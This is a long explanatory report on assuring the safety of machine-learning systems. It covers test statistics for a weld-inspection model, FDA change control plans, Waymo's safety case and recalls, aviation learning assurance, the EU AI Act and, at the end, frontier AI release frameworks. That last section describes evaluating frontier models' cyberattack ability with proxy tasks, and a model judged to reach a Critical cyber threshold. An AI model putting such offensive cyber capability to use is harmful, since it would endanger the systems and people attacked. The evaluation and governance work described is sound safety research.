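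The usual calculation is McNemar's test, which ignores the welds on which the two versions agree. If neither version is better, each of the other 16 welds is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The chance that at least 9 of them go against the new version is

```
P(9 or more of 16) = sum over k = 9, ..., 16 of C(16,k) / 2^16 = 0.40
```

A 40% chance is no evidence that compression made the model worse. That chance would have been below 5% only if the new version had lost at least 12 of the 16.

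Nor is it good evidence that compression did no harm. An approximate 95% upper bound on the increase in the miss rate is

```
(9 − 7 + 1.645 × √(9 + 7)) / 1,000 = 0.0086
```

or about 0.9 percentage points, which is a lot for a model that missed 1.2% before. A team that wants to show that a new version is no worse should choose a margin beforehand, such as 0.5 points, and require the bound to stay below it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and the compressed model would fail it.

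It also fails R1. The earlier attempts had used up nearly all of the 5% risk that the company accepted for its first release. Even if the company allows another 5% for each new version, the limit is 12 misses in 1,000, and its 14 misses give an upper bound of about 2.2% on the miss rate. The approved version passes on the same welds, but it is exactly at the limit.

So the new version fails a requirement that the old one meets, although the paired test finds no difference between them. The company needs both calculations because one checks the new version against the requirement and the other compares it with the old version. If the company checked only whether each version was significantly worse than the last, it could approve five updates in a row that each added two misses, and end up with a model that misses 22 cracks in 1,000.

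The compressed model may still be usable. A lower cut-off would catch more cracks and could probably still meet R2, since the first version flagged only about 1% of sound welds against a limit of 5%. But if the team chooses the cut-off by looking at these 14 misses, it needs to test that cut-off on other welds.

### Reusing the test welds

If one weld in 50 is cracked, a new test set of 1,000 cracked welds requires about 50,000 X-rays, so the team will want to use each set for many versions of the model. How quickly a set stops giving valid evidence depends on what the developers learn from each test. If they see which cracks the model missed, they can add similar images to the training data, and the next score on those welds will be weak evidence of how well the model finds cracks in other welds.

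Suppose instead that someone outside the team keeps the images and tells the developers only whether each version passes or fails. If the developers stop at the first pass, they can still divide the risk as before while using a single set. Ten attempts at 0.5% each carry a total risk of at most 5%, because after a given number of fails the developers would submit the same next version whichever welds were in the set.

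A product that is updated for years will be tested again after its first pass. The developers may make different changes after a pass than after a fail, so over ten tests they could try any of 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 versions. Dividing 5% among all of them would allow only 4 misses in 1,000 on each test instead of 12. This is a worst case, and real developers don't exploit every result so efficiently. Still, the team should budget for new welds rather than assume that keeping the old ones secret will keep them valid forever.

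A worn-out test set is worth keeping for regression tests. It can no longer show that the miss rate is low, but it can show that a new version misses a crack that the last five versions all found.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally need a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Review can be slow, with a median of 162 days for AI devices authorised in 2024, according to Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

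A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get future changes approved along with the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that an approved device needs no further application for a change that follows its plan, provided the device remains safe and effective. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts.

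The description of modifications lists a few specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, support for other makes of scanner, and better performance for a particular group of patients. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every device will get the same update, and whether updates will install automatically. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

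The modification protocol covers how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes the pass conditions, so the maker commits to them before there are any results. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version, because small declines between versions can add up unnoticed. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release that version. The maker may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is sensible if a disk broke during the test, but it also gives the maker a reason to look for an unrelated cause whenever a version fails.

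The impact assessment evaluates the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. FDA also suggests a table that links each planned change to the methods that support it. The table serves much the same purpose as the links in change impact analysis.

Several invented examples show where a plan's permission ends:

- A patient monitor's maker retrains its model to reduce false alarms, as planned, and discovers that it can now predict a crisis before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this.
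- Software that examines skin lesions may run on new smartphones if their cameras meet the specification in the plan. It may not use a thermal camera, which the plan doesn't mention.
- A maker of ventilator software carries out a planned update but has to determine the correct answers by a different method from the agreed one. It needs a new submission, even though the update was in the plan.

The ventilator example is the strictest. Under a similar plan for the weld model, even a planned update would fall outside the plan if the expert who labels the cracks retired and the company switched to ultrasound. Departing from a plan generally makes a medical device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

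The guidance is only a set of recommendations. Its appendix lists good questions for makers, including how they will keep developers from learning too much about test data they reuse, and whether they can return devices to an earlier version. It doesn't specify how many times test data can be reused or how large a decline in performance is acceptable.

The current edition of FDA's guidance, from August 2025, has the same three parts. It includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* also lists guidance on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for medical devices in general among FDA's priorities for 2026, and RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has finalised principles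 for adopting them.

### Fibresolve, version 2

Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 2 adds another model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

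They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Other patients whom it correctly didn't flag | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required version 2 to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. It passed easily, but the margin is generous. Version 1 found only 41% of the patients with the disease, so a 10-point drop would mean finding about a quarter fewer of them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues based the margin on the lower end of version 1's confidence interval, which makes it depend on the size of the original study. A smaller study would have had a wider interval and would have allowed an even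 looser margin. The margin should depend instead on how many missed diagnoses are acceptable.

The paper also reports a McNemar test with a p-value of 1.00. Each version flagged exactly 63 patients, so this value is consistent with a test of whether one version flags more patients than the other. Such a test would not show whether one version makes fewer errors. The published figures imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. A paired test of those ten cases gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is only weak evidence of improvement.

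IMVARIA already had version 1's results on these 300 patients when it developed version 2. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues kept the patients out of the training data, but acknowledge that reusing them does not amount to an independent validation. The update also did not improve detection among patients whose lungs still worked well, where both versions found only 11.8% of those with the disease.

### How many devices have a plan

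Most makers don't use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Almarie and colleagues counted 28 among 168 devices (16.7%) in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 22 plans cleared in 2025.

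These counts can't all be right if they measure the same thing, because 28 in 2024 and 22 in 2025 already add up to 50. One possible reason is that FDA's database and the device's public summary didn't match for 9 of the 34 devices in the radiology review, so the reviewers had to resolve the differences by hand. Plans are still uncommon by any count, and nobody seems to know why. Dabek and colleagues conclude only that makers face barriers that research has yet to identify.

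Outsiders also learn little about existing plans. In 72% of cases, Dabek and colleagues found all four elements they looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a plan for notifying users. The radiology review found no public summary that described continuous monitoring or a threshold for retraining. The makers may have given FDA these details privately, but hospitals would still be unable to check the thresholds.

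A device can get worse without anyone changing it. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for governing medical AI, points out that FDA's adverse-event database can't capture gradual degradation because it isn't a reportable event.

### Checking assumptions during operation

Safety engineers call a safety case "shelf-ware" if nobody opens it after approval, a criticism that Feakins and colleagues trace to 2008. A dynamic safety case is meant to prevent this by linking the argument to data from operation. Its main tool is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses a set threshold, the claim loses support. The number of welds inspected per day is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

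The weld company can get one useful indicator with little extra work. Inspectors read every image, so when they find a crack, the software can record whether the model flagged it too. Among 10,000 welds, about 200 are cracked, and inspectors find about 180 of those. If the model missed exactly 2% of these cracks, it would miss 8 or more only about 3% of the time. If its miss rate had risen to 5%, it would miss 8 or more about two-thirds of the time. The company could therefore set a threshold of 8 misses per 10,000 welds and treat Goal 4 as unsupported when the count reaches it.

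The indicator covers only the cracks that somebody saw, so it leaves out the ones that inspectors overlook, which the company bought the model to find. The company still needs to cut open or re-examine a few welds that both readers passed.

Goal 8 needs its own indicator. The approved model's upper bound of 1.6% leaves 0.4 percentage points of the 2% limit for cracks that the model flags and the inspector dismisses. If inspectors working alone overlook 10% of cracks, the total stays within the limit if they wrongly dismiss at most 4% of the flags on those cracks. The company could check this by planting images of known cracks among the day's work. About 75 second looks without a wrong dismissal would be enough. But an inspector takes a second look only after passing a weld the first time, so the company would have to plant about 750 ordinary cracks to get 75 second looks. It could plant fewer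 if they were faint, but inspectors would then probably dismiss more flags than they do in normal work.

Indicators help only if somebody has decided what happens when one crosses its threshold. The pipeline company might have a second inspector take over the model's job until the team finds the cause. Without such a rule, people will be tempted to dismiss the result as a false alarm, and sometimes they will be right. A threshold with a 3% chance of a false alarm in each period has about a 26% chance of producing at least one over ten periods.

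### When the supplier changes the model

So far the company has known when its model changed. Suppose it also uses a language model hosted by a supplier to turn inspectors' notes into repair orders. The supplier can replace the model without telling the company. The company can't detect the change by hashing the weights because it doesn't have them, so its evidence may describe a model that is no longer in use.

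A supplier may offer a fixed version of its model under a name it promises not to reuse. The company should accept the offer and record the name with its evidence, but the name reliably identifies that version only if the supplier keeps its promise. Attestation that each answer came from the audited model, as in the enclave protocols, would be stronger evidence if the supplier provided it.

Otherwise the company can send the same test notes every day and compare the results. This would quickly reveal a change that broke the format of the orders. Small changes in accuracy are harder to detect because the answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. If the model normally gets 95% of orders right, the company would need about 3,100 test notes to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop to 94%. With daily tests, a changed model could also process up to a day's orders before the next test, so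 the company should store every order with its date and be able to recheck it.

The contract with the supplier can help more than statistics can. The company can ask for notice of every change and for a few weeks in which both versions are available, so that it can run a paired comparison before switching. A small customer may not get these terms, in which case it should claim less. For example, it can replace the claim "the model writes correct repair orders" with "an engineer checks every repair order before a crew acts on it", which remains true whatever the supplier does, as long as the engineer really checks.

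A change control plan doesn't solve this problem, because a maker can't get approval for a change it learns about afterward. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once on the market.

### How much to test again

Full retesting after every change is the safest policy, and it is sometimes practical. At 200 milliseconds per image, the weld model can process 1,000 stored images in under four minutes, so the team should rerun the old tests every time. But it can't afford to collect and label 50,000 new X-rays each time the programmer updates a library.

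A compromise is to carry the old result forward and measure only the difference. The new version's miss rate equals the old one's, plus the share of cracks newly missed, minus the share newly caught. The team can run both versions on a year of field images and have the expert label only the images where the two disagree. If the old version flagged 40 welds that the new one passes, the expert checks 40 images to find every newly missed crack. This comparison doesn't find cracks that both versions miss, but the old miss rate already includes them.

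This works only if the old bound was far enough below the limit. The approved model's bound is 1.6% and the limit is 2%, so the bound on the increase must be below 0.4 points. Even if the new version missed no crack that the old one caught, the comparison would need about 750 cracked welds to show this. Adding two 95% bounds also leaves only 90% confidence in the total. The compressed model's possible increase of 0.9 points is far too large. If the first test had given a bound of 1.9%, almost no comparison would have been large enough, and the team would have needed a full test for every update. A larger initial test therefore reduces the testing needed for later updates.

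After some changes, a team cannot rely on the old test result and a comparison of the two models' answers. A new X-ray unit produces images that the old test never covered, so the old miss rate is no longer a valid starting point. Retraining allows a comparison in principle, but it usually changes more answers than compression does, and the bound on the difference in miss rate grows with the number of disagreements. Small errors also add up when a team carries a result forward through several updates, so it should run a full test again after a fixed number of them. The team should choose that number before the first update, when no release depends on it yet.

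## Use in driverless vehicles, aviation and European product law

The pipeline company has so far set its own limits and decided for itself when to test again. Makers of driverless cars, aircraft and many AI products have less freedom, because outsiders can demand evidence from them. Those outsiders differ in when they can ask and in whether they can refuse:

| | Driverless cars in the United States | Aircraft in the European Union | High-risk AI under the EU AI Act |
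|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the requirements | Mostly the operator, guided by voluntary standards | EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, drawing on industry standards | EU law, with the details left to standards bodies |
| What counts as evidence | A safety case, driving records and simulations | Records showing that the developer met each objective | Technical documentation, including signed test reports |
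| Who checks it | Some states before launch, the federal regulator mostly afterward | EASA, before approval | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an outside body |
| What happens if it falls short | Recalls, or limits on where the cars may drive | The system gets no approval | Correction, withdrawal from the market or fines |

### UL 4600 and the ISO standards

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Developers who follow it write a safety case. The third edition added driverless trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

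According to UL, the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't mandate any particular technology. A developer could rely on cameras alone or add radar and lasers, as long as the safety case justifies the choice.

Most of UL 4600 lists prompts, which are topics the safety case has to address, and mistakes that engineers often make. A developer can skip many of the prompts by explaining why they don't apply. An assessor then reviews the case. The assessor must be independent of the project but may work for the same company, so the standard doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company sees the evidence.

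Three international standards cover parts of the same problem:

- **ISO 26262** deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor wire or a software fault that disables the brakes.
- **ISO 21448** deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken. SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker is an example. The standard separates hazardous situations that the developers know about from those they don't, and expects them to search for the second kind.
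- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, applies both ideas to trained models. It covers data sets, training and the safety argument for the learned component. It also addresses confidence in the software tools that developers use to build a model, as UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* explains.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella framework that other safety standards fit into. A developer could use ISO 26262 for the brakes, ISO/PAS 8800 for the pedestrian detector and ISO 21448 for bad weather, then combine the results in one UL 4600 safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient on their own for highly automated driving, and recommends adding UL 4600 and a newer ISO document on automated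 driving.

### Waymo's case before launch

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published how it builds its safety case, but not the complete case. The main claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* describes as central to Waymo's method. Waymo therefore has to decide and justify what counts as a reasonable risk.

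Its engineers divide the hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's own hardware and software, such as a failed sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as turning across traffic through too small a gap. Operational hazards arise in service, as when a passenger gets out in a dangerous place. The engineers write their claims in tables, in ordinary language, and separately assess how credible the arguments and the evidence are. They designed this process partly to limit confirmation bias.

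Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. That month it published its record there, which covered 6.1 million miles, with a trained operator at the wheel for all but 65,000 of them. Its cars had been in 18 collisions or lighter contacts. Simulations indicated another 29 would have happened if the operators hadn't taken over.

This was much more than most developers had published, but it could not show that the cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the formula for tests with no failures, Waymo would have needed about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. After 6.1 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate was about 40 times the human rate.

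So Waymo needed other evidence, and some of it came from simulated crashes. Its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and replaced one of the vehicles in each with a simulated Waymo car. They published the results in March 2021, after the launch. The simulated car avoided all 52 collisions when it replaced the driver who had started the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of 39 collisions and made another 10% less severe.

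The results are encouraging, but the reconstructions contain only crashes that human drivers had, so they provide little evidence about mistakes that a driverless car might make but a person rarely would.

### The audit, the school buses and the closed lanes

Waymo (2025) announced in November that the certification company TÜV SÜD had completed independent audits of its safety case programme and remote assistance. EVMagz reports that the safety case programme met an industry best practice and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the content and structure of assurance cases. A company can meet this standard without showing that its cars are safe enough, just as the weld team could draw a correct diagram that left out Goal 8.

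In the same month, Waymo was fixing a simple but serious fault. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses had their red lights flashing and their stop arms out. The company finished installing corrective software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. (A recall of this kind is usually a software update, and the cars need not go back to a workshop.)

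On 6 November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and most of the reported incidents happened after the new software was in place. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. The department said that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a police car slowing traffic. It described the cars as an "imminent hazard to public safety", according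 to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning intersections where a person directs traffic. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem.

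Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving on similar roads and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The school bus violations do not prove that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. But passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a crash, so a car can do it repeatedly without affecting the crash rate. The number of violations per stopped bus is the relevant figure and would be a sensible safety performance indicator. To show with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation, a modest number for a fleet of this size.

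The regulators could act only because they already had power over the cars. Carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects after launch rather than approving driving systems beforehand. California requires a permit, which it can restrict or withdraw. Arizona, where Waymo launched, let companies certify that they met the state's conditions.

Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, has been more open about its claims. It published the top four levels of its argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. According to FleetOwner, Aurora completed the safety case before launch in 2025 and briefed federal and state agencies on its readiness, though a briefing isn't an approval. Within weeks of the launch, its supplier, the truck manufacturer PACCAR, asked it to put an observer back in the driver's seat, which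 none of the agencies had demanded. Aurora agreed, although it maintained that the truck didn't need one.

### Learning assurance

In aviation, the regulator checks the evidence before passengers depend on the system. Test flights can't verify the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures, and a trained network has no readable code that engineers can trace to requirements, so EASA asks for "learning assurance".

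EASA defines learning assurance as the planned and systematic work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting system must meet its requirements, and must also cope with new inputs and small disturbances. EASA draws the process as a W:

1. The developer sets requirements for the learned component and defines its operating domain.
2. The team specifies, collects and checks the data, and keeps the training and test data apart.
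3. It trains the model and records the choices it made.
4. It tests the trained model, including how much worse the model could do on new data than on the data it has seen.
5. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. It tests the converted model and checks the results against the original requirements.

The first four steps form the first V of the W, and the last two form the second. Conventional software needs only one V, which runs from requirements down to code and back up through testing. A machine-learning model needs the second because conversion can change its outputs, as compression did with the weld model.

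Much of this resembles AMLAS, the method behind the SMIRK safety case, but EASA can refuse approval. It also adjusts its demands to the role of the AI. The 2024 edition of its guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act without supervision. In November 2025, EASA made its first formal proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI.

The aviation industry is writing its own standard for showing compliance, called both ARP6983 and ED-324. Two standards organisations, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee for it in 2019. EUROCAE opened a draft to public comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from that month give June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard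 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Companion documents on use cases and reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

### Proving advice for drones

Engineers have tried out ideas from the draft standard on ACAS Xu, a system that warns drones about nearby aircraft. It advises the drone to carry on, turn gently left or right, or turn sharply left or right. The original design looks up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and these take up less than 3 megabytes.

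ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case for learning assurance. The table already contains the intended answer for each situation it covers, so the developers have a specification. Each network also has only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, whereas a network that takes weld images has at least hundreds of thousands.

With so few inputs, researchers can replace some of the testing with proof. In 2017, a team at Stanford developed a program that searches a range of inputs for one that breaks a rule. If it finds none, the rule holds for every input in that range. The team proved that all 42 networks it checked for one rule would never advise the drone to carry on when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, over the stated range of distances, angles and speeds. For another rule, the proof succeeded for 41 networks and timed out for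 the other four. The program also found violations of some rules that ordinary tests might have missed.

No sample of test flights could support such a strong conclusion. But the proof covers only the rules that somebody wrote down, and it assumes that the drone's sensors report the right distance and speed. Each network also has just 300 artificial neurons. Researchers from the French aerospace industry have proposed a hybrid that keeps parts of the original table for situations where nobody can show that the networks agree with it. The hybrid uses more memory, but its safety argument doesn't depend on the networks being right everywhere.

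### What the AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act covers many products and uses, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because it performs a safety function in a regulated product, or because its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The list includes safety components in the gas supply but not oil pipelines, so the weld company's model is probably high-risk if its pipeline supplies gas to European customers.

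Under the Act, anyone who develops a system and puts it into service is its provider, even if only for their own use. Before putting its model into service, the pipeline company would have to write technical documentation showing how the model meets the Act's requirements. The documentation describes the system's purpose and design, the origin of its data, its risks, the measures of performance and the plan for monitoring it in use. It also includes test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

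The Act requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. R1 fits this description well. But the Act sets no figure for the threshold and doesn't require a confidence bound or a count of failed attempts. It requires only that accuracy be "appropriate". A company that wrote "at most 10% of cracks missed" would satisfy the requirement to define a threshold, and anyone who objected would have to argue that 10% isn't appropriate.

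Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking that a system meets the requirements. Who carries it out depends on the system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses on the list, including hiring and gas supply | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards in full, and otherwise a notified body |
| AI with a safety function in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Whoever assesses the product under existing law |
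| AI in aircraft, cars and machinery | Whoever the law for that sector names, since most of the Act doesn't apply directly |

The pipeline company wouldn't need a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. It would check its own documentation, sign a declaration and start using the model. National authorities could ask for the documentation later, order the company to correct or withdraw the system, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers give the company a reason to be honest, but an authority may not check the documentation until something has gone wrong.

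### When a change needs a new assessment

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change to a system already on the market that wasn't foreseen in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications. This is similar to the FDA's change control plans for medical devices.

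Suppose the weld company compresses its model without having planned to. The compressed version fails R1, so its compliance is in doubt and the change is probably substantial. If that version had passed comfortably, the company could reasonably have concluded that it needed no new assessment. The company therefore has to test the new version to find out which procedure applies.

Someone who substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the legal duties, but may lack the evidence to fulfil them. The 2026 amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), specify that the original provider must help by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Such help could benefit customers of hosted language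 models, who have no access to the weights.

### Late standards and later deadlines

Harmonised standards are meant to turn words like "appropriate" into criteria an engineer can check. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

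In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. Slides in a Council of the EU document give the next deadline as August 2026, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives it as August 2025. The organisations missed both later dates for most of the standards.

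EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the EU AI Act standards to appear. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider runs its organisation, while the requirements on data, accuracy and robustness are in a different part of the Act. The European Parliament lists the other standards as still in development.

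This matters most for products whose makers may do their own assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, they can do so only if they also apply standards or official specifications that cover all the requirements on the AI system itself. Outsiders have difficulty judging what is delaying the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the standards' development more transparent.

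The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which should have applied from August 2026. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the listed uses, including the weld model if the pipeline carries gas.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If one unit has been lawfully sold by the relevant date, later units of the same model are also exempt. The pipeline company could therefore put its model into service in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Retraining the model to catch more cracks might end the exemption, which gives the company a reason not to improve it.

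### Where fixed rules work

"Stop for a school bus with its stop arm out" is a good fixed rule because everyone knows what the car should do, and a camera on the bus can record whether it does. A regulator can enforce the rule without reading Waymo's safety case. Even if Waymo had shown from its crash statistics that its cars were safer than human drivers, the rule would still have exposed the fault in how they handled school buses.

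Few hazards are easy to describe completely. A rule against entering closed lanes is simple to state, but a closure may be marked by cones, a sign on a ramp or a police car weaving across the road. Someone has to argue that the tests cover enough of these variations. UL 4600 allows for that argument but sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a weak argument can be hard to reject before an accident.

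The AI Act sets the procedure, the paperwork and the penalties, but it lets the provider choose the most important number, which is the threshold a system must meet in testing. The provider usually also judges whether the system has met it. A standard that specified how to choose the threshold would help more than another list of required documents.

Aviation has firm limits and a regulator that can refuse approval, but this makes the process slow. Its joint committee began work in 2019 and still hasn't published the main standard, while Waymo has grown from a small service in Phoenix to more than 4,000 cars. If those cars prevent serious injuries, delaying them by seven years would also have led to deaths. The same caution makes more sense for airliners, which are already extremely safe.

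A regulator can use different approaches for different parts of the evidence. For weld inspection, it could fix the maximum miss rate, the confidence level and the number of attempts, since these are the figures a company is most tempted to adjust. It could leave the company to argue that its test welds resemble those in the field, because no general rule can settle that. An outside welding engineer would have to accept the argument before any crew uses the model.

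## Release decisions for frontier AI models

The weld model has one task, so its makers could set a limit on missed cracks and test it on welds like those in the field. People use the same frontier model to write software, explain a diagnosis or check a lease, and its developer discovers many of these uses only after release. Without a fixed operating domain, nobody can show that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. The developer also can't narrow its claim by excluding some uses, as the weld model's makers did with the widest pipes.

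A new frontier model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked and that nobody specified, so the developer has to repeat the old tests and also devise harder ones. Retraining the weld model, by contrast, might change how many cracks it finds, but it won't add an unrelated ability such as hacking into the pipeline's control room.

Developers therefore state many of their safety requirements as risk thresholds. They describe an ability that would make a model dangerous, and what they will do if a model acquires it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have "sufficiently minimized" the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. People have to judge what counts as sufficient, whereas a computer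 can check whether 9 misses in 1,000 meet R1.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide whether their own models are safe enough to release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, while internal councils at Google DeepMind review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they also set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards are inadequate.

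### Arguing that a model can't do it

In 2024, the simplest argument for releasing a model was that it lacked the ability to cause serious harm. Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out this "inability argument" for cyberattacks at what is now the UK AI Security Institute. It has four parts:

1. Risk models describe who might use the AI model to attack whom, and how.
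2. Proxy tasks stand in for the steps of each attack, since nobody can test a model by letting it attack a real hospital.
3. Evaluators run the tasks in a defined setting and record the results.
4. If the model fails the tasks, the developer claims that it doesn't have abilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

Suppose one risk model is that a criminal with little training uses an AI model to lock a hospital out of its own records. The proxy task might be to break into a copy of a small hospital network. If the AI model fails all 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1%. A 1% success rate could still mean about 100 successful attacks if 10,000 criminals each tried once. All 300 attempts were also on one network, so they are weak evidence about other hospitals.

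The proxy task should be easier than the real attack. If the model can't break into a simplified network, it probably can't break into a well-defended one. Failing a task harder than the real attack would prove very little. Evaluators also have to bring out the model's full capabilities, which METR says developers' policies call for. A model without the right software tools may fail a task that it could complete with them, and a criminal may have those tools.

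Feakins and colleagues criticise the template for attaching evidence directly to a claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no argument in between. The missing argument would link what the test measured to what the company wants to conclude, like the step from Goal 5 to Goal 4 in the weld argument. The claim is also too strong, because no set of failed attempts can establish that there is no risk.

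### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

The inability argument works only while models fail the tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reached the company's highest cyber threshold:

| Step | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Critical: the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step |
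| First tests | By 7 August, internal evaluations had left OpenAI unable to rule out that the model was at this level |
| First decision | Expand the tests, and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
| Result | The model meets the threshold |
| Final decision | Release on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions |

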